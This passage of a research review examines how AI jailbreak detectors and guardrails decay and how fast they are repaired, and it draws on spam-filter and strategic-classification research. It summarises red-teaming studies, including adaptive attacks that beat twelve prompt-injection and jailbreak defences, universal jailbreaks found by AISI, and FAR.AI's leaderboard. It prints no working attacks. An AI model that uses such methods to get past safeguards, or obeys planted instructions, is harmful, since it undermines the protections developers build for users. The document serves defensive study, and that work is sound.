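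Training the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Most new ones were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to recognise, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. This required enough labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers labelled only the first week of data and retrained every two months, the detector missed 4.5 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, no better than a frozen one.

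The detector decayed more slowly than Drebin, an Android malware detector that missed about half of all malware over its first two years. But even a small miss rate matters when attackers can try again. If misses were random, someone trying different jailbreaks against a detector that misses 5.5 percent of them would have a better than even chance of getting one past it within 13 attempts. At 0.3 percent, it would take 231. Real misses aren't random, since a prompt that gets past a detector once will probably do so again, and on a site like JailbreakChat it would soon collect votes. But the model behind the detector may still refuse the prompt.

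### Simulated use and unsuspecting attackers

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from only 76 prompts. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt on JailbreakChat, so they simulated usage by drawing ten prompts a day. Half the time they favoured prompts with more votes, to imitate novices who pick popular ones, and half the time they favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trends. They paired each draw with a different harmful request. They took the other 900 or so jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after relabelling it by hand.

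Much of the measured drift therefore came from changes in which of the 76 prompts were popular. Shen and colleagues also say that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, that source could have supplied few new texts in the second half of the year. A detector that kept encountering new texts might have gone out of date faster.

The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to beat it. People in 2023 were trying to get past the safeguards on ChatGPT and other models, so some of the changes in the data may be adaptation to OpenAI's fixes. Those changes still count as drift for this detector, because the attackers are assumed not to be responding to it.

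It also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages and those generated by a program. The researchers tested two program-generated kinds separately, and even the detector with weekly retraining caught only 10 and 14 percent of the attempts that produced harmful answers. Another method, which pairs a suspicious prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them, caught 51 and 79 percent. This method doesn't depend on familiar wording, so its performance didn't decline over the ten months, but it did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks.

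A guardrail can fail against an unfamiliar attack on the day of its release. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail from Meta's Llama Guard family blocked 72 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 percent when the researchers used three types of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Training on the wrong data can also do more damage than age. *JailbreaksOverTime* reports that Meta's ready-made detector PromptGuard missed 13.1 percent of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, while the detector frozen after one month missed 2.0 percent despite going nine months without an update.

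### A guardrail updated within a day

If new types of attack matter more than age, a defence should be judged partly by how quickly it recovers from a new type. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed a test of this kind, in which researchers give a defence a few examples of a new jailbreak, then measure how well it blocks that jailbreak and unseen variants, and how many harmless requests it refuses.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that makes such updates in a commercial product. The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies uses the system, called SESG, to update a guardrail for its business customers. Each update goes through five steps:

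1. Sangfor's security staff confirm a new threat, describe it and supply at least 30 examples. They learn of threats from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. The software also looks for clusters of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the training data. The staff spend about two hours on this step.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless. This takes about five hours.
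3. The software checks the examples and runs them past the current guardrail. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
4. The software trains a new guardrail on these examples and those kept from earlier rounds, which takes about six hours.
5. The new version passes if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it narrowly fails, it gets about eight more hours of training. If it scores below 90, the process returns to step 2, and after a second failure the staff take over.

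A round therefore takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four new threats a month. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help once staff had confirmed them. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the examples didn't handle well.

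Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six of the threats, as F1 scores out of 100. Three were new types of jailbreak, and the other three were topics the guardrail had never learned to block.

| New threat, in order | Original guardrail | Version just before the threat's own update | Version just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak type A | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
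| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Jailbreak type B | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Jailbreak type C | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Frequent updates shortened the time that each new attack worked, but updates for earlier threats helped only a little with later ones. By the time jailbreak type C arrived, five updates had raised the guardrail's score on that attack from 58.0 to 68.7. The update for type C then raised the score to 97.0.

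The 16 to 24 hours also cover only part of the repair time, because the count starts when staff begin to confirm a threat. It leaves out the time before anyone notices the threat, which can matter more than the speed of the update. The paper mentions a release review but gives no duration for it.

Detecting new threats automatically is hard. The system in *AdaptiveGuard* updates itself when an input looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on the same six threats, it never reacted to the false claims about territory or the misinformation about physical dangers, because those requests looked like ordinary conversation.

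Sangfor has a commercial interest in these results. Two of the paper's eight authors work there, and the lead author did the research as an intern at the company. Most of the test data came from Sangfor's own customers, but the authors have published the test sets. They also recreated three published attacks that the system hadn't trained on, and the final guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on them.

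The 14 successes are limited evidence about adaptation, because a topic the guardrail doesn't cover is a gap in its rules, and people may ask about it without trying to evade anything. Some of the topics are political content that the company must block under local rules, which has little to do with the misuse that worries most AI safety researchers. For the jailbreaks, Ming and colleagues tested each version on fixed sets of examples. They don't report whether attackers changed their methods after an update, or how soon.

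*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove people from the process. The system searches for published jailbreaks and research papers, and when it misses a harmful prompt but catches the model's answer, it adds the prompt to its records. Starting with no records, it went from catching 3.3 percent of attacks to 80 percent after seeing about 90 of them. Most of that gain comes from having any examples at all, and the researchers deliberately tested it with older models that have weak safeguards of their own. The system also can't learn from an attack if it misses both the prompt and the answer.

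Even a defence that is easy to change can stay out of date if its owner isn't there to update it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied an online game in which players write instructions to protect an AI model and try to break through each other's defences. Players put a changed defence in place within a day after 17 percent of successful attacks, and within a week after 21 percent. Most hadn't returned to the game that week, but 78 percent of those who had made a change. Later attacks of the same kind succeeded 55 percent of the time if the owner had changed nothing, and less often if the owner had made a change. Players have much less at stake than companies do, so these delays are weak evidence of how fast a business would respond.

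### Training the attacker and the guardrail together

A developer can have a program look for new jailbreaks instead of waiting for people to find them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail this way over 20 rounds. In each round, an attack program kept disguising requests until the current guardrail misjudged them or the program ran out of attempts, and the researchers then trained the guardrail on the results. The attack program also improved, as its collection of strategies grew from 50 to 200.

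The program disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that the guardrail wouldn't learn to treat every disguise as a threat. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the guardrail let 80 percent through, compared with 59 percent when the researchers left the disguised harmless requests out of its training.

To see whether the repeated rounds helped, Qi and colleagues trained other guardrails on the same number of examples. All of them took nine standard tests:

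| How the guardrail trained | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of attacks from the final attack program | 89.6% |
| On new attacks each round, from the final attack program | 92.5% |
| On new attacks each round, from an attack program that improved alongside it | 95.0% |

The guardrail trained on a fixed set of examples missed about twice as many harmful prompts as the one trained alongside an improving attacker, even though the fixed examples came from the strongest version of the attack program. A guardrail seems to learn more from attacks aimed at its current weaknesses than from a fixed collection.

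One of the nine tests uses prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The DARWIN guardrail caught 95 percent of them, while six other guardrails caught 31 to 81 percent. Some of these products therefore miss many jailbreaks that have been public since 2023. The lowest scores may be somewhat unfair, because *JailbreaksOverTime* found that many prompts in the collection have no harmful request attached, and letting such a prompt through isn't necessarily a mistake.

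The gains partly carried over to families of attack that Qi and colleagues kept out of the training. These attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time against an early version of the guardrail and 26 percent against the final one. They succeeded 49 percent of the time against a guardrail trained with an attack program limited to its first 50 strategies. But the researchers wrote these attacks in advance and didn't let them change in response to the guardrail, so even this test measures performance against unfamiliar attacks more than against adaptive ones.

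Qi and colleagues got less encouraging results for defenders from two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, which had also trained an attacker and a defender together. Their own attack program, allowed up to 60 attempts at each harmful request, succeeded on between 92 and 100 percent of requests against the four defenders they tested. Those defenders were fairly small models trained to refuse, without a separate guardrail, so the DARWIN guardrail might do better against an attacker it hadn't trained with. But Qi and colleagues don't report how it fares against the LSA and MAGIC attackers, or against human experts who study it for weaknesses that the attacker used in its training never found.

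## How long do AI safeguards hold against determined experts?

A safeguard can block every attack on a published list and still fail against a new one. The listed attacks worked against some earlier model, and developers have often trained the new safeguard on them or on similar attacks. A determined expert can go beyond the list, using each reply to guess what blocked the last attempt and change the next one, and needs to succeed only once. The frozen detector that still caught about 95 percent of ordinary jailbreaks after ten months faced people who mostly shared and reworded known prompts, so its record is weak evidence of how it would perform against such an expert.

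### Twelve defences and attacks made to fit them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how misleading it can be to test defences against a fixed list of attacks. They took 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and tailored attacks to each. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an e-mail, web page or file so that another person's AI model will follow them.

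In most of the attacks, a program proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to propose a better input. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attack they thought most likely to beat it.

| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of fitted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
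| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure, but the attack got past it every time.

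Three of the defences would look nearly perfect if judged only by the fixed attacks that come with the same test. Nasr and colleagues also report these attacks' success rates, which were as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign.

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it, so the contest doesn't show how a typical participant would have done alone. The collective result is still relevant, because a safeguard in public use also faces many people.

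These results are strong evidence that experts can beat each of these defences, but weak evidence about how long that takes. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computing power to test whether each defence worked at all. Their program also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which help an attacker a great deal and which a company can hide. They mostly tested the defences one at a time, whereas a large developer runs several together. However, they report that their attacks still worked when they combined detectors. They recommend detectors as one layer of a defence because detectors stop less skilled attackers cheaply.

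Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. Several of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have to defend their models against such attacks.

### What an attacker learns in 15 attempts

An attacker with 15 attempts is more likely to succeed than an attacker with one, even without learning anything. To measure adaptation, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts.

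Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested AI models against adaptive attacks in 21 scenarios. In each scenario, one model, the defender, has a job, such as answering support tickets, and must not do a particular thing, such as reveal a referral code. A second model, the attacker, controls some of the text the defender reads. The attacker sees the defender's responses and can revise its attack for up to 15 rounds, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Three models each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

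| Defender | Attacker succeeded in round 1 | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has slightly higher figures, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent after 15 rounds. In either version, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the failures. The success rate was still rising in round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

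Most of the increase seems to come from learning. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its previous attempts and the defender's replies with one that couldn't. Each had 15 attempts per contest. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without won none.

Jain and colleagues favoured scenario designs in which successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, so the gap between the first round and the fifteenth may be larger than it would be for randomly selected tasks. The attackers were AI models that sometimes refuse to attack, so skilled people might have succeeded more often.

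The same study shows why attacks collected from one model are a poor test of another. The researchers saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The inputs worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12 percent against the other two. A company that tested its product with attacks collected from a competitor's product would see most of them fail, even if a new attacker could soon find others that worked.

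Fixed measures did stop some of the adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust its original task over later, contradictory additions. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, the attacker's wins fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, even though it again had up to 15 rounds to find a way round the new paragraph. In a scenario where the defender had to protect a password, it lost 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

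In another set of contests, letting the defender see the attacker's earlier attempts cut the attacker's success rate from 57 to 31 percent. Companies can get a similar advantage by monitoring accounts across conversations, but most tests of safeguards don't include this monitoring.

### Ten minutes, seven hours and six hours

AISI tests the safeguards of commercial systems, often working with their developers. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

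The rise in expert effort from 10 minutes to more than seven hours comes from this work. The comparison covers only two systems, which AISI doesn't name, and only requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK government's description of the rise as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations therefore makes it sound broader than it is.

The 10 minutes also exclude the unknown amount of time someone else spent finding the weakness, which was already public when AISI's expert used it against the first system. The expert had to develop a new attack for the second system, so the ratio of 40 compares looking up an attack with inventing one. Having to invent an attack is still a real gain for the defender, since a novice can look up a public one, but the ratio doesn't mean that inventing an attack became 40 times harder in six months.

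Progress has been much slower in other areas. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to protect.

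AISI's results from 2026 are mainly about hacking. Its testers got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This was probably the GPT-5.5 jailbreak that led OpenAI to update its safeguards several times. The result can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, so it doesn't show whether safeguards got stronger or weaker between the two tests.

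OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in testing before its release. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post that cites OpenAI's own documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of that testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before the release.

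Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with a copy of such a program may need far less time and skill than the people who wrote it.

### Two models that held and two that didn't

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses money instead of time, and it is better suited to comparing companies because Timm and colleagues tried the same attacks on every model. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from their building blocks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The table shows how many turned out to be universal in at least one area of misuse in July 2026:

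| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Chosen by the expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones, even though the expert's combinations weren't tailored to any model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, reports a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok's weakest area.

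The conditions were almost identical, but Timm and colleagues first tested the two stronger models at a medium reasoning setting and the two weaker ones at a high setting. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have favoured the models that did worse.

Newer versions didn't always improve in every area. The expert's set contained 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, in the other four areas. The predecessors of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every attack.

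GPT-5.5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's test, although AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for the model, apparently in about six hours. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including AISI's automated technique. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks because of the cost, but note that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. OpenAI had also updated its safeguards between the two tests, which may have helped.

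The $14,000 figure therefore doesn't indicate how much a skilled attacker would have to spend. If an expert charged $200 an hour, six hours of work would cost $1,200. The leaderboard is a very large version of the fixed list, so a model that passes it may still fail against an attacker who adapts. It is more informative about the models that failed, since an attacker who can break a model for $58 without adapting has little need for an expert.

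In other ways, the leaderboard may make attacks look easier than they are. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and an ordinary customer who sent that many about nerve agents might lose their account long before finding a jailbreak that worked. The dollar figures don't account for bans, new accounts or the risk of arrest. The graders also checked whether answers were specific and consistent, but such answers could still be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow. AISI gives the same caveat about its own results.

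OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and on work with outside testers. OpenAI also checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Those checks show whether old weaknesses have come back, but someone has to look for new attacks to find them.

### How much time does investment buy?

The pessimistic reading of this evidence is that every safeguard fails. Experts beat all 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues and every system in AISI's 2025 report. The models that held in FAR.AI's test had failed against stronger attacks or probably would. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits this view. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, but AISI's testers still found some within hours.

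The gap between $58 and more than $14,000 can be read optimistically, as suggesting that investment in safeguards delays attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the best results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview about the leaderboard.

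Both readings can be true, but delaying a persistent expert by a few hours helps only if repairs are fast. Suppose an expert needs one working day to find each new universal jailbreak and starts again the day after each fix. If the developer takes 14 days to repair each one, a working jailbreak exists for 14 of every 15 days, an exposure share of 93 percent. One-day repairs, which Sangfor's system roughly achieves once staff have noticed a threat, would reduce that share to 50 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent would require both one-day repairs and jailbreaks that each take nine days to find.

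Most people who want to misuse a model aren't experts, and the hours a jailbreak takes may matter much more for them. A novice may be unable to do what takes AISI's specialists seven hours, unless someone publishes the result. A novice would also need a long time to turn the model's answers into a biological weapon, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, and the developer can ban and report the account in the meantime. Hacking leaves less time for this because an attacker may be able to use the model's help the same day. It is therefore worrying that the most recent jailbreaks on record are for hacking, while the most impressive gains in AISI's figures are for biology.

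To fix jailbreaks quickly, companies also need to hear about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

There is also a limit to how long the best safeguards can keep a given dangerous capability from malicious users. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability but malicious users can't easily use it. Governments and companies could use this period to fix vulnerable software, for example. But the cost of building a model with the same capability keeps falling, and estimates cited by AISI in late 2025 put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model has the capability,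 users can cheaply remove its safeguards, even if closed models still resist attack.

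## Why do some fixed rules last?

One SpamAssassin rule still matched a lot of spam a year after its publication, but spammers got around some of Hotmail's new filters within a week. This difference depends largely on whether attackers gain enough from a change to make it worthwhile.

Suppose a rule blocks a share b of an attacker's attempts. The attacker makes n attempts, each success is worth v, and it costs c to change the attack so that the rule no longer catches it. The rule then costs the attacker b × n × v, and an attacker who wants to make money will adapt when

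b × n × v > c

For example, let b be 17 percent, about the share of spam that the long-lived rule matched. Suppose a spammer sends 1 million messages and would have to spend $500 to change the software. If each delivered message earns $0.0001 on average, the rule costs the spammer $17, so changing the software isn't worthwhile. If each earns $0.01, the rule costs $1,700, and the change is well worth making. The break-even point is about $0.003 per delivered message.

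The b in this formula should include only attempts that would succeed if the attacker got past this one rule. Most spam matches several SpamAssassin rules, so evading one of them may gain the sender very little. Similarly, n should include only the attempts an attacker can make before the defender blocks the new version too. At a million messages a day, the spammer who loses $17 a day needs 30 days to recover the $500, so the change loses money if the filter's developers respond within a week. Fast repairs can therefore discourage attackers from adapting.

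The formula fits spammers better than it fits someone who wants help with a weapon. That person may need only one success but value it at $100,000, so any bypass that costs less is worth finding. The long life of some spam rules is therefore weak evidence that safeguards against the most dangerous misuse will last.

A rule can also stay in use long after it stops working well. When Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues ran public YARA rules on malware samples, the rules missed much of the malware.

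### What the attacker has to change

Security analysts often rank detection methods by how much trouble they cause an attacker. The best-known ranking comes from David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which puts the easiest things to change at the bottom of a pyramid and the hardest at the top. From bottom to top, the levels are:

| What the defender detects | What the attacker must do |
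|---|---|
| The hash of a file | Change a single bit of the file |
| An internet address | Switch to another address, for example through a proxy service |
| A domain name | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces left on a network or computer | Work out which detail gave the tool away and fix it |
| A tool | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
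| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco wrote the post after the security company Mandiant published a February 2013 report on a hacking group. He noticed that defenders were discussing the report's long list of domain names, which the group could easily replace, much more than its details on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The ranking reflects his experience, and the post doesn't measure how hard each level is for attackers to change. The ranking is still influential, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building detection around its higher levels.

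A filter that looks for a jailbreak's exact wording is near the bottom of the pyramid. As described earlier, changing one word in ten was enough to make many blocked ChatGPT jailbreaks work again. A filter that recognises the underlying trick would be higher up.

How hard it is for attackers to change a piece of information also depends on how the rule uses it. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes phishers who sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked Facebook accounts. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers added punctuation and images. Facebook then began checking internet addresses, and the phishers had to use networks of hijacked computers to get round the checks. Bianco puts internet addresses near the bottom of his Pyramid of Pain because replacing one is easy, but it is harder to find many that look plausible for the owners of the hijacked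 accounts.

Attackers may keep using the same attack for years when changing it takes a lot of work. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, examined records of attacks on more than a million computers. Most attacks on any given version of a program used the same vulnerability, and an exploit (a working method of attack) lasted about two years before another replaced it. The arrival of new exploits depended more on how quickly users updated the software than on how much time had passed. Attackers apparently saw little reason to develop a new exploit while the old one still worked against enough users. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, later showed mathematically that attackers put off developing a new exploit when it takes a lot of work up front.

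### Whether the attacker notices

Attackers have no reason to spend money getting round a rule if they don't know it is blocking them. Stein and colleagues divide the contest between Facebook and its attackers into four phases. In the first, the attack runs undetected, and in the second, Facebook has detected it but is still preparing a response. In the third, the response works but the attacker hasn't noticed, and in the fourth, the attacker is looking for a way round it. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. For example, it may let a suspected phisher see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else.

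This is harder for an AI guardrail, because a refusal immediately tells the user that the attempt failed.

### Reach, tools and easier targets

The more of an attacker's targets a rule protects, the more the attacker gains by beating it. If only one in ten of the spammer's recipients used the filter in the example, b would fall to 1.7 percent. Even at $0.01 per message, the loss would be $170, too little to justify spending $500. This may partly explain why spammers paid more attention to AOL and Hotmail than to SpamAssassin.

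Market share also affects which systems people attack. In 2008, the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used game theory to estimate when criminals would start writing malware for Macs. If antivirus programs stopped about 80 percent of attacks on Windows computers, Macs would become attractive at a market share of around 16 percent, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*. We can get nearly the same figure by assuming that Macs have no defences and that all computers are equally valuable. With a Mac share of m, an attack on Windows succeeds on 0.2 × (1 − m) of all computers and an attack on Macs succeeds on m. The two are equal when m is 16.7 percent. If Windows defences stopped 95 percent of attacks, the threshold would be 4.8 percent.

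A small system's rules may last because hardly anyone is attacking it, and they may start to fail as it becomes popular. Better security can even contribute to this failure. In the model in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026), better security attracts users, and a larger user base attracts hackers.

Few spammers write their own software, so a way around a rule also takes time to reach them. The software's developers have to notice the rule, change the program and release a new version, which the spammers then have to install. According to SpamAssassin, this can take several months, during which the rule remains highly effective.

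But a developer can spread the cost of a change over many customers. In the example, a spammer who loses $17 won't spend $500 on a fix. If 30 spammers each lose $17, they lose $510 in total, so a developer who sells them all the same fix could just cover the cost. Jailbreak websites make copying even cheaper, since one person finds a prompt and everyone else can use it for free.

Finally, an attacker may find it cheaper to attack something else. Chip cards still prevent counterfeiting well, partly because criminals can use stolen card details online instead. Similarly, someone who could beat a strong AI model's guardrail for $5,000 has little reason to if a weaker model would give the same help after a $58 search. If the weaker model's guardrail improved, the strong model's guardrail would have to withstand more attacks.

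### A filter that expects disguises

If defenders know roughly how hard each change is for an attacker, they can try to predict how the attacker will respond. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer.

The game starts with an ordinary filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. The spammer knows all the filter's scores and looks for the changes that would get a message through with the smallest total penalty, but makes them only if that penalty is less than the message is worth. In the experiments, getting a message through was worth 20 units, and adding or replacing a word carried a penalty of one.

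The defender then builds a second filter. For each message that looks innocent, this filter identifies the spam messages a spammer could have disguised to produce it and estimates how common they are. The filter blocks the message if it is more likely to be disguised spam than real mail, after allowing for the greater harm of blocking real mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list:

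| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When innocent words were added to the spam, the ordinary filter missed all of it, while the second filter did about as well as the ordinary one had done on undisguised spam. The second filter wrongly flagged at most one legitimate message in each of these tests.

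However, the spammer in these tests was still trying to beat the ordinary filter. The results show that a defender can prepare for a predictable response to an old rule, but the new rule might fail once spammers learn about it. The researchers also ran the game for several rounds, and it never stabilized. Words that spammers added in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers stopped using them, which made the words useful as a disguise again. Even in these longer games, the spammer used a simplified model of the filter.

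### Committing to a rule in public

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who publishes a rule and cannot change it afterwards. The people judged by the rule see it and change their behaviour if they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

Suppose a review site wants to accept only accounts that had at least 100 followers before buying any. Each extra follower costs $1, and acceptance is worth $20 to the account's owner. If the site sets the limit at 100, an owner with 81 followers can buy 19 more and get in. But if it sets the limit at 119, an owner who starts with 100 will pay $19 to reach it, while one who starts with 99 would have to pay $20 and gain nothing. The fixed rule now accepts exactly the accounts the site wanted, even though everybody knows it.

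The disadvantage is that honest owners with between 100 and 118 followers also have to buy some, or the site will reject them.

This approach works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, which have the form

cost of moving from x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here x is the person's starting position and y is the position they move to. The formula gives each position a score and measures the difficulty of moving by the difference between the two scores, as with the followers. The defender then only has to choose one cut-off score. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that uses a sample of labelled cases to find a cut-off close to the best possible. Even the best possible rule may be poor if cheating is very easy.

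For arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar conjecture, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily add words but would lose money by removing a web address or phone number, since the review would no longer bring in customers. Their rule did better than a standard classifier even when spammers made only small changes and those assumptions were somewhat wrong. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have behaved.

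A wrong estimate of the costs can do much more damage than this. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) studied a defender with only one chance to choose a rule. They proved that for any error in the estimated costs of changing different features, there are cases where a rule that looks perfect does no better than guessing. They constructed these as worst cases, so a typical error may do much less harm.

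One recommendation is to choose a range of plausible costs and pick the rule with the best worst-case performance across that range. The rule's guarantee holds even if costs change later, as long as they stay within the range. A defender who expects attacks to become cheaper could therefore include lower costs in the range, although a wider range generally means a stricter rule or one that makes more mistakes.

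### Should defenders keep the rule secret?

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is a common argument against relying on secret designs, but it doesn't transfer perfectly to filters. A cipher's users can quickly replace a stolen key, but a filter usually has no separate key, and someone who knows exactly what it blocks can look for something it allows.

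There are still good reasons to publish a filter's rules. SpamAssassin's developers say that rules that look excellent in a small test often show weaknesses once more people examine them and try them on other mail. Secrecy also may not last. Spammers worked out AOL's system by trial and error. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that attackers can efficiently learn enough about a simple filter that adds up weighted features to write messages that evade it.

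Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting increase in errors the "price of opacity" and identifies when publishing the rule is better. In the review site example, an honest owner with 100 followers who doesn't know about the cutoff of 119 may not buy the followers needed to pass, so the site will wrongly reject the account. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when people have to guess the current rule from past ones, the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes is higher.

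These results apply best when the defender wants many people to pass and those people will try to. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a good student applying to a good college, where both sides benefit from admission. A phisher and a bank share no such interest, so the argument for openness is weaker there.

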